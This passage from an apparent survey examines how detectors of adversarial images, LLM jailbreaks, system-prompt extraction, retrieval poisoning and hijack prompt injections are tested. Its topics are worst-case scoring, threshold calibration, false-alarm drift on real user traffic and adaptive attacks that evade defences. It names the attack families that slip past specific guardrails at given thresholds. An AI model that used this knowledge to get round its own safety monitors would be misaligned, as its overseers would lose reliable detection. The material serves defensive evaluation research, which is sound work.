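An attacker can use only the attack family that a detector handles worst, so *MEAD*, the 2022 framework for testing image detectors, uses a worst-case score. For each picture, it generates several attacks with the same maximum perturbation size and discards those that fail to fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on a picture only if it flags all the remaining attacks. If a detector had an independent 90% chance of catching each of four attacks, it would score about 66% (0.9⁴). The score falls as the tester adds attacks, so two results are comparable only if they use the same set of attacks.

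Many of the attacks in *MEAD* use the same search algorithm with different objectives. The usual objective, cross-entropy, pushes a picture towards a wrong class. An objective based on Gini impurity pushes it towards the region where the classifier is least certain. Two others maximise the change in the classifier's probabilities. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for feature squeezing and LID, a detector that measures the local geometry of a network's internal features. Each figure is an average over seven attack sizes, where size is the sum of all pixel changes.

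| Detector | Cross-entropy | Gini impurity | All four objectives, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| LID | 69.6 | 88.9 | 50.8 |

A test with only cross-entropy attacks would have put feature squeezing 23 points ahead, and one with only Gini attacks would have put LID 15 points ahead. Feature squeezing's worst-case score is slightly above its Gini score because the two scores cover different pictures. If the Gini attack fails on a picture but another attack succeeds, the picture counts only towards the worst-case score.

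The Gini attack is a good test of how feature squeezing handles an unfamiliar attack, since no one had used that objective to test detectors before. LID and two other supervised detectors had trained on attacked images, but only on cross-entropy attacks of one size. The other two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, trained only on clean images. In the worst-case test, a supervised detector had the best average AUROC on CIFAR-10 (71.8, against 66.4 for feature squeezing), while MagNet was best on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (93.4, against 90.7 for the best supervised detector). Training on one attack therefore gave no consistent advantage against the other attacks. All five detectors are old, and the attackers did not know which detector they faced.

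A small experiment in *MEAD* with artificial two-dimensional data illustrates the trade-off in training on more attacks. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on them and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on them and 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks. A detector trained on both was 66% accurate on cross-entropy attacks and 80% accurate on Gini attacks. For each attack, it was more accurate than the detector that hadn't trained on that attack, but less accurate than the one trained only on it.

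### Unequal freedom in the same rotation

Even when two detectors go through the same rotation, one may have more freedom to adapt to the missing family. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) provides an example. It covers attacks that append an optimised string to a harmful request. At each step of reading a prompt, a language model has some uncertainty, called entropy, about the next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy tends to rise and stay high once the optimised string begins.

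The detector first measures the typical entropy and its spread on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every user's message. It then expresses the entropy at each token t of the message as Zₜ, the number of spreads above the typical value, and keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The constant k controls how quickly W grows. Suppose the values of Z are 0.5, −1, 1, 1.2 and 0.9, and h is 3. With k = 0, W goes 0.5, 0, 1, 2.2, 3.1 and triggers an alarm at the fifth token. With k = −0.5, W goes 1, 0.5, 2, 3.7 and triggers an alarm at the fourth.

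Alshaalan and Rodrigues call the detector training-free, but they choose its threshold h to maximise F1 on labelled attacks and harmless prompts. F1 combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of attacks caught, false alarms and attacks missed. The baseline, windowed perplexity, splits the message into windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens and scores it by the window whose text is least likely under the model. Its threshold is chosen the same way. In ordinary cross-validation with k = 0, the standard setting for this kind of running total, the new detector had an average F1 of 0.81 over six language models, compared with 0.77 for the baseline with the best window size for each model.

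The next experiments used sets of three, four and five attack families. Each family in a set was withheld in turn while the threshold was tuned on the others. The table shows the average F1 on the withheld family.

| Families in the rotation | New detector, k = 0 | New detector, k = −0.5 | Baseline, best window for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
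| 5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The baseline wins by 0.01 to 0.02 if k stays at its standard setting of 0, and the new detector wins by 0.02 to 0.03 if k is −0.5. The paper's table includes only the second comparison, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues claim in their conclusion that the advantage from the main test carries over to attack families withheld from tuning. They do report the k = 0 results in the text.

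Neither comparison is fair. For each combination of model and missing family, the baseline uses whichever of its five windows has the highest test F1. No user could do this, because the best window for an attack is unknown until the attack arrives. The new detector with k = 0 has no such advantage. With k = −0.5, it also benefits from results on the missing families, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues singled out this setting after it gave the best F1 on all six models in tests that included every family.

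In ordinary cross-validation, using the best single window for all six models gives an average F1 of 0.76, about 0.01 lower than choosing a window for each model. Choosing one for each withheld family as well can only increase this gap. The baseline's lead over k = 0 is therefore about what this extra tuning should add, and might vanish if its window were fixed. Moving k from 0 to −0.5 adds 0.04, enough to put the new detector ahead. A fair test would either fix both k and the window in advance or choose both on the remaining families in each round. Without such a test, the results do not establish which detector is better on unfamiliar attacks. The AUROCs are just as close, at 0.87 to 0.90 for the new detector with k = −0.5 and 0.87 to 0.89 for the baseline.

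Much of the fall in F1 from about 0.8 to 0.5 comes from the smaller number of attacks in each test rather than a failure to generalise. The main test has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, so a detector that catches 84% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of 0.82. With the same error rates on a withheld family of 200 attacks and the same harmless prompts, it would catch 168 attacks, miss 32 and raise 202 false alarms, giving an F1 of 336 / 570 = 0.59. The TPR and FPR would show how much performance the detector actually lost.

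### Detectors that transfer almost perfectly

Some detectors do about as well on attack families withheld from tuning as on familiar ones. AdvGuard, introduced in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. It links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. A neural network then classifies the resulting clusters by the strength and arrangement of the links, without using the text of the queries. When each of four attack families was withheld in turn, AdvGuard caught between 99.9% and 100% of the withheld family and raised no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless examples per round.

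This result is plausible because all four attacks pursue the same goal by sending many variations of a request, and the network detects that pattern. It is weaker evidence that the network would catch an attacker who gets the system prompt with one well-chosen question. The rotation was also easier than the paper's main test, in which AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attacks hidden in ordinary traffic and flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. Nayan and colleagues also set the minimum similarity for a link after comparing recall and F1 on attack queries at seven settings. Unless those queries excluded the family under test, that family influenced this choice even though the network never trained on it.

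In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report similar success with images. They adapted CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, to distinguish natural photographs of faces from attacked ones. They trained on a single attack and tested on all eight, which is a harder test than leaving out one family. The table shows accuracy for four of the attacks.

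| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | Tested on BIM | Tested on TIM | Tested on TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95% | 99.85% | 98.39% | 94.47% |
| BIM | 99.74% | 99.81% | 99.17% | 96.47% |
| TIM | 98.45% | 98.41% | 99.78% | 99.09% |
| TIPIM | 98.84% | 97.76% | 99.34% | 99.50% |

The exception is TIPIM, on which the detector trained on FGSM still had 94% accuracy but a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacked and natural pictures, of only 84%. Accuracy can be much higher than macro-F1 when one class is far larger than the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference between physical and digital perturbations.

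The detector handled TIPIM well after training on TIM, and vice versa. A leave-one-family-out test would have kept TIM in the training data while withholding TIPIM, and would probably have missed the weakness. This is the same problem as with AdvBench and HarmBench. The remaining six attacks all follow the classifier's gradient in similar ways, so success on one after training on another is weak evidence that the detector would catch a new kind of attack. A tester can measure how closely families are related beforehand by training on each one alone, then withhold related families together.

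The face detector may also have scored well partly by telling two photo collections apart. Its natural training pictures came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, whereas Zhang and colleagues made the attacked ones from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version. This can't fully explain the results, because the TIPIM pictures also came from CelebA-HQ and were harder to detect. Testing the detector on unaltered CelebA-HQ pictures would show how many it wrongly flags.

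Harmless data can make a rotation too easy even when it contains no such shortcut. Nayan and colleagues drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same pool, so only the attack in each round was unfamiliar. When they mixed attacks with real conversations from the WildChat collection, AdvGuard still caught 98% of the attacks, but its false positive rate rose from zero to 3.4%.

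## Experiments that carry a threshold to new traffic

A detector's false-positive rate depends on both its threshold and the harmless inputs it receives. A threshold set on one collection of prompts may produce far more false alarms than planned on real users' prompts, even if the attacks stay the same. To measure this, a tester sets a threshold on one source of harmless inputs, keeps it fixed, and counts the errors on other sources.

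### The sampling error of a threshold

Benign calibration sets the threshold at a quantile of harmless scores, so the threshold depends on which prompts the designer drew. For a 5% target and 200 calibration prompts, the standard error of the true FPR is about √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.5 percentage points, so the true FPR usually lies between 2% and 8%. For a 1% target on the same 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.7 points, about 70% of the target, because the two or three highest scores determine the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, the standard errors fall to 0.7 points for the 5% target and 0.3 points for the 1% target.

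A threshold set at a simple quantile is also slightly too low on average. Suppose the designer sets a 1% threshold at the 198th lowest of 200 scores, so that two prompts exceed it. A new prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, and three of these lie above the threshold, so the expected FPR is 3/201 = 1.5%. Conformal calibration corrects this by moving the threshold up to the 199th score, which gives 2/201, just under 1%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compares the two approaches for language models used as classifiers. At a 1% target, the ordinary methods missed the target by about 1.2 points on average, and conformal calibration stayed within it. Claude had the largest overshoot, 3.0 points, and gave only 11 different scores. With so few values, many harmless inputs share a score, and a small change in the threshold can flag all of them.

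A stricter guarantee needs many more prompts. According to a bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a threshold set for a target rate q on m harmless inputs has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a true FPR of at most

q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

For q = 5%, m = 200 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 14.6%. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,400 calibration prompts. The real error is usually much smaller, because the bound covers every possible threshold and every distribution of scores. These calculations assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration prompts.

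### Calibrating without attacks

None of the formulas above uses attack data. *TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tests whether labelled attacks would help set the threshold. Its detectors protect chatbots that retrieve documents before answering. The attacker plants documents that are harmless separately but together suggest a false connection, for example between a company and drug trafficking. The detectors link similar sentences into a graph and look for a context that splits into loosely connected groups. Dahal and Xiong set a 1% threshold once with only harmless queries and once with labelled attacks added. Across four detectors and two datasets, the share of attacks caught differed by at most 0.07 points.

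The close agreement is almost inevitable, because both procedures aim for the same FPR, which depends only on harmless inputs. Dahal and Xiong could therefore set the threshold without attacks, but attacks matter more for choices about the score. One of the detectors combines the graph score, with a weight of 0.4, and a measure of how many names the documents share. A weight of 0.25 would have caught 39.6% of ordinary attacks instead of 32.6%, but Dahal and Xiong preferred 0.4 because it did better against attackers who adapt and raised fewer false alarms.

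The 1% threshold also depended on how many sentences the chatbot retrieved, a setting that has nothing to do with users or attackers. When a threshold set with six sentences was applied to ten, the FPR rose to between 5.2% and 6.5%. Applying a threshold set with ten sentences to six lowered the FPR to 0.1%. Dahal and Xiong advise operators to recalibrate on fresh harmless queries after any change to the number of sentences, the retriever or the model that measures similarity. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* covers a related case, in which developers update the language model whose activations a detector reads.

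Even with the pipeline unchanged, the FPR depends on which harmless queries users send. On the HotpotQA dataset, every false alarm from the graph detectors came from the quarter of queries whose supporting documents were least alike. The detectors' FPR was 1.3% to 3.2% in that quarter and 0.3% to 0.8% overall. An operator whose users often ask questions that connect distant subjects can therefore expect a rate higher than the overall one.

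### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with five detectors, four chatbots and twelve jailbreak families. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the chatbot. MTK uses the distance ranking of a prompt's harmless and malicious neighbours, and GradSafe compares the gradients that prompts produce. HiddenDetect checks the internal activations for signs of refusal, and the linear probe applies logistic regression to those activations. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, checks for improbable text.

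Each threshold was set for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions that people wrote for training chatbots. The table shows the FPR of the same thresholds on ToxicChat, which consists of prompts from real users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
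| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that sampling error could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of 20 exceeded 5%. The small calibration set doesn't explain the excess either. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR on real users stayed below its rate with the Dolly threshold.

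The FPR of MTK and the linear probe rose partly because their reference data also contains Dolly prompts. Other Dolly prompts therefore score as especially harmless, which lowers the threshold. Windowed perplexity has no such reference data, yet its FPR more than doubled on every chatbot, so real prompts must also differ from curated ones in ways that affect an ordinary text filter.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false alarm rate close to 5% but substantially lowered detection rates. MTK's average TPR over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, and the linear probe's fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the detectors' earlier success had come from flagging far more traffic than the designer intended, so a comparison at the nominal 5% would have overstated their performance.

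### High AUROC with almost no detections

At the corrected thresholds, a detector can miss almost all prompts from an attack family without this being visible in the averages. SAA is an attack that wraps a harmful request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. On Llama-3, MTK ranked SAA prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.918, but it detected only one SAA prompt in 500 (a TPR of 0.002).

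Small changes in the threshold can reverse such a result. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of real users' prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. That difference is 11 false alarms among 500 prompts, or about one and a half standard errors of the false-alarm rate when a 5% threshold is set on 200 prompts. Two designers with different calibration samples could therefore report opposite conclusions about this family.

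Results were worse at a 1% target, where no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the best average AUROC was 0.962. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity had a much lower average AUROC than MTK (0.574 against 0.935) but caught more attacks at the 1% target (17.1% against 12.5%), partly because it caught every SAA prompt. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would have chosen the worse of these two detectors by comparing AUROC.

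All the attacks were published, static jailbreak prompts, so the results describe gaps that exist before an attacker starts looking for them.

### Changing the reference prompts

How well a threshold works depends on the underlying scores, and MTK's scores depend on its 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA, none of them from the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the 5% threshold each time and averaged over three versions of the reference set. Each cell gives the TPR for SAA, then the average TPR for the other eleven families.

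| Reference prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 replacements shaped like SAA | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to perfect, but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points. Ordinary replacements had neither effect, so the shape of the new prompts caused both changes. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much with ordinary replacements as with the new ones. On Mistral, the new references lowered detection of SAA and nearly eliminated detection of everything else.

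MTK flags prompts whose pattern of neighbours is unusual, rather than prompts close to malicious examples. On the three chatbots where SAA usually got through, its prompts had fewer malicious references among their neighbours than harmless prompts did. Adding similar examples changed that pattern, but also changed what counted as normal for other prompts.

Randomly redrawing the reference data, with the test prompts fixed, moved the TPR for SAA on Mistral anywhere between 0% and 100%. Of about 50 random seeds tried, MTK's published seeds, which determine the reference set and other details, gave the highest average AUROC on three chatbots and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how anyone chose the seeds, but arbitrary seeds would almost never rank so high on all four. Testing only the published version would therefore make MTK look better than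 it would with typical seeds.

### Badly placed thresholds and poor ranking

A frozen threshold can fail because the scores have shifted or because the detector can't tell attacks from harmless inputs. Setting a new threshold can fix only the first problem. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* draws a similar distinction between the quality of a ranking and the quality of the decisions based on it.

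In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, after setting each threshold for a 1% FPR on 399 harmless prompts and freezing it. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the type of attack. All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, missing at most 14%. They did badly on hijack injections, which hide an instruction in a document to change the chatbot's task, for example by making it answer in emoji. They also flagged 13% to 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks.

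The table shows the results for 150 hijack injections. The last column gives the results after Biswas reset the threshold for a 1% FPR on the harmless documents themselves. For the fourth detector, he asked a language model whether the input contained an injection and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR, frozen | Missed, frozen | Missed, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
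| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% | Not reported |

Correcting the false alarms leaves the first three detectors with almost no detections. ProtectAI-v2 ranked hijack injections below harmless documents more often than above them, so no choice of threshold could fix this. Biswas traced the ranking problem partly to the surrounding text. The same harmlessly worded instruction scored 0.600 on average inside meaningless padding and 0.007 inside coherent text of the same length.

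He attributes the judge's failure entirely to its threshold, since it still ranked attacks well. Its FPR was a tenth of the target, so an operator had room to lower the threshold. It is less certain how many more attacks that would catch, because MTK had a similar AUROC on SAA and caught almost none of it at 5% FPR. Answering that requires the figure missing from the last column.

Even when a threshold is set using only harmless inputs, the choice of those inputs can decide the result. Biswas tested the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on injections with openly harmful content, using thresholds from four sets of harmless inputs, each aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. The detector missed 22% of the injections with the threshold from his usual source, and 68%, 85% and 100% with the other three. A designer who compared these results before choosing a source would be tuning on attacks, even though every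 calibration set was harmless.

Sending borderline cases to a human reviewer would still have let most of the missed attacks through. The detectors gave these attacks, on average, at least 99% confidence of being harmless. This is partly because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028. But the missed attacks' average scores were well below even these low thresholds.

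### Thresholds that detectors ship with

Many operators skip calibration and use the default threshold of 0.5. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this default on 47,611 examples. Jev is a commercial model designed to return reliable probabilities, and the judge is GPT-5.5.

| Detector | AUROC | Missed at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
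| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| Language-model judge | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% |

At their default settings, both versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged a larger share of harmless inputs than of attacks. The pooled data makes this result look more general than it is, because 86% of the attacks came from one dataset, BIPIA, and 97% of the harmless inputs came from another. Biswas had left out many BIPIA categories because they contain ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, that a detector is arguably right to pass. Lan and colleagues describe no such filter, so some of the misses they report may not be clear errors.

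They also applied temperature scaling, which many papers call calibration although it doesn't choose a threshold. It turns a detector's raw output z into a probability σ(z/T), where σ is the logistic function, and fits T so that the probabilities match observed frequencies. Changing T doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. It doesn't affect decisions at 0.5 either, because σ(z/T) exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is positive. Prompt-Guard-2's probabilities became more accurate, but it missed exactly the same attacks.

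Some default thresholds fail even though the detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs well. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), one small model had an AUROC of 0.933 on 250 prompts but caught only 9.6% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5. An ensemble in *GuardNet* (2026) raised too many false alarms at 0.5, and increasing its threshold to 0.65 improved F1 from about 0.77 to 0.92. Correcting an excess of false alarms requires only harmless inputs.

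*Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes a threshold correction that depends on the attack. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector caught none of the prompts from DrAttack, which splits a request into harmless-looking parts. At 0.03 it caught all of them. The paper proposes using the lower threshold whenever a prompt resembles DrAttack. This rule makes DrAttack a tuning attack and provides little evidence of how well the detector would catch the next attack family with low scores.

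Papers that report the TPR at 1% FPR often set the threshold on the same harmless inputs they use for the evaluation. *Passing the Test You Trained On* does this and acknowledges that it favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. Comparing this TPR with the TPR at the default threshold still helps to show whether a detector does poorly because its default threshold is badly set or because it ranks inputs badly.

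### How much a local threshold adds

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) directly measured how much a detector gains from different amounts of tuning. The detector finds an input's nearest neighbours among about 65,000 labelled examples, at several layers of a language model that can also read images. Its score is the average share of neighbours that are attacks. Its four settings are the number of neighbours, how much the activations are compressed, the range of layers and the threshold.

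They compared three versions. The shared version has one group of settings for text and another for images, both chosen on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 together. The threshold-only version resets only the threshold for each language model, and the fully calibrated version chooses all four settings again. Each choice had to keep the FPR on validation data within 0.1%. The table gives the F1 on the test data.

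| Model and input | Shared | Threshold only | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |

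The largest gains came from the threshold. A shared threshold has to be high enough for whichever model gives harmless inputs the highest scores. For images this was Gemma-3, which needed 0.899, so the shared threshold was 0.90. Phi-3.5 needed only 0.682, so the shared threshold made the detector miss many attacks that it had ranked correctly.

Gemma-4 provides the cleanest test because Azov and colleagues had not used it to choose the shared settings. Resetting its threshold raised F1 by 0.17 on text and 0.30 on images. This step needed no attacks because, with the other settings fixed, the lowest threshold that meets the FPR limit also misses the fewest attacks. However, the reference examples still include about 20,000 attacks.

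Full calibration helped in some cases and hurt in others. For Phi-3.5 on images, the search covered 175 combinations of the other three settings and ended with a threshold of 0.06. The fully calibrated version met the 0.1% limit on validation images but flagged 10.7% of the harmless test images, while the threshold-only version flagged none of the 460. For Gemma-3 on text, both versions exceeded the limit on the test data, with FPRs of 4.3% and 6.0%. For SmolVLM2 on text, no threshold met the limit even on the validation data, and Azov and colleagues treat that result only as a diagnostic.

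The rival detectors also drifted. PIShield, which the researchers had likewise tuned to the 0.1% limit, flagged every harmless test input. In their reproduction of PIShield, they had fitted the classifier and set the threshold on the same validation data, which makes a threshold look safer than it is.

### Defences without a threshold

Fixed-parameter defences also reduce accuracy on benign inputs by an amount that depends on the traffic. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, for example, the purifier DC-4 reduced accuracy more on photographs with text than on shop pages. If a filter reduces accuracy by 3 points on one kind of picture and 10 on another, and the share of the second kind rises from 10% to 50%, the overall loss rises from 3.7 to 6.5 points even though the filter is unchanged.

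Fixed parameters can still transfer better than a tuned threshold. Azov and colleagues tested two commercial language models that were asked whether each input was an attack. The models had no threshold and received the same instructions for all inputs of a given format. GPT-4.1-Mini had an F1 of 0.93 over all the test data, higher than any of the tuned detectors, and flagged at most 0.2% of harmless inputs. JailGuard, which compares a model's responses to altered copies of the input, ran at its published thresholds. It flagged 8% of harmless texts and 13% of harmless images, far less than some detectors whose thresholds were chosen to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs.

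A fixed answer is a disadvantage when its errors are of the wrong kind. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the other commercial model, flagged no harmless images but missed 75% of the injections in images. An operator might accept a few false alarms to catch more of them, but a yes-or-no answer includes no score on which to set a threshold. A filter's user has a similar problem when the filter begins to reduce accuracy on harmless inputs by more than before. The user can weaken the filter until that accuracy recovers, which requires no attack examples, but this makes the filter a tuned defence and may let more attacks through.

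## Adaptive attacks on both kinds of defence

Most of the results so far come from static attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester designs an attack for the particular defence, and the outcome depends on what the tester knows, what counts as success and how much effort the tester spends.

### Knowledge, success and effort

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists, so the attack is static. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's design and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and the training procedure, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Testing the limited-knowledge attacker is worthwhile only if the detector stops the zero-knowledge attacker and fails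 against the perfect-knowledge one, because otherwise those two results already show whether the limited-knowledge attack would succeed.

An attack's success is defined differently for each kind of defence. Let f be the classifier, x′ the altered input and y its true class. Against a filter T, the attacker succeeds if f(T(x′)) ≠ y. Against a detector with score s and threshold τ, the attacker must both cause a wrong output, f(x′) ≠ y, and raise no alarm, s(x′) ≤ τ. If an attacker alters 100 pictures, of which 80 are misclassified and 50 raise no alarm, but only 30 meet both conditions, the success rate against the detector is 30%, and counting either condition alone would overstate it.

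An attacker's effort includes the size of the permitted change, the computation, and the number of queries and restarts allowed. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack until it succeeded and measured how much more it had to alter the image because of the detector.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

The ten detectors came from seven papers published over about a year. Six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, because the original tests had used weaker attacks. When Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to each detector, five gave no extra robustness, three gave only a little, and two helped only on simple images.

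One of the ten, by Gong and colleagues, was a network trained to separate attacked pictures from clean ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the pictures from a strong static attack. It had learned a real difference between attacked and clean digits, but the adapted attack removed that difference and evaded detection every time, while the average change to the picture rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 in ℓ2 distance. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the detector did poorly even against attacks not adapted to it, flagging 40% of clean pictures when set to catch 70% of attacks.

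Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested by their designers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences, chosen from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the original papers had included an adaptive evaluation, but these often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

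The thirteen defences included both filters and detectors. One filter compressed each picture by keeping only its strongest frequency components. Tramèr and colleagues had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier behind it, compared with 15 for a classifier without a filter. One detector compared the classifier's scores on a picture with its scores on noisy copies, much as feature squeezing does with simplified copies. Their attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

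Complicated defences were no harder to defeat. One defence combined several generative models, four measures of fit for each class and a detector for unusual scores. Its designers had attacked all the parts together and failed to break it. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four measures had much influence on the result, so they concentrated on that one, dealt with the detector separately and reduced accuracy to 1%.

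Another defence, an ensemble, reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every colour value by up to half of the full scale. That is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and a classifier of ten equally common classes can then be right at most 10% of the time. The original attack must have missed many changes that would have worked. A better attack reduced accuracy to 5% with changes of about 3% of the scale.

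No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation can't be automated. Running one standard attack on a filter and a detector therefore doesn't treat them equally, because the attack may be better suited to one of them. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the original evaluations did not show that the thirteen defences work, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

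### Testing the attack

If an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is too weak. Tramèr's reduction can show that a claimed detection rate is implausible, but it doesn't examine the attack behind the claim. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by building a version of the defence that is certainly vulnerable and checking whether the attack defeats it. For each clean picture, the test works as follows:

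1. The tester makes two groups of randomly altered copies. The inner copies lie well within the permitted distance ε of the original, and the boundary copies lie exactly at ε.
2. The tester passes both groups through all the classifier's layers except the last and records the resulting features.
3. The tester trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it can't separate them perfectly, the tester skips this picture.
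4. The old layers and the new last layer together form a classifier with two classes, "inner" and "boundary". It puts the original picture in the inner class, so every boundary copy is an adversarial example within the permitted distance.
5. The tester runs the original attack on this new classifier and records whether it finds an adversarial example.
6. For comparison, the tester tries about as many random changes as the attack tried.

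Suppose the attack succeeds on 35 of 100 pictures and the random search on 5. The attack missed a known adversarial example for each of the other 65 pictures, so its failures against the real defence are weak evidence of robustness. If the random search succeeded on 90 pictures, the test would be too easy for us to learn much about the attack. The old layers stay in place because they may contain whatever made the original defence hard to attack.

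An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the tester uses only boundary copies that the detector doesn't flag, so that an undetected adversarial example is certain to exist. But the detector was designed for a different task and may flag almost nothing here, in which case an attack that ignores it can still pass. In the inverted version, the tester uses only boundary copies that the detector does flag, and reverses the detector's decision. The attack must then find an input that the detector would normally flag, which it is unlikely to do by accident.

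Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks that defeat these defences passed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Most of the thirteen were already known to be weak, so the result shows that the test detects bad evaluations but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the planted examples may be easier to find than real ones.

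### A purifier with and without knowledge of attacks

These studies show that static results can be badly wrong for both kinds of defence, but not whether adaptation changes which kind ranks first. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this directly, because it includes an attack-informed and an attack-agnostic version of the same purifier. The attack-informed version learned from pairs of attacked and clean pictures how to turn the attacked one into the clean one. The attack-agnostic version adds random noise to the picture and removes it with a generative model trained without attacked pictures.

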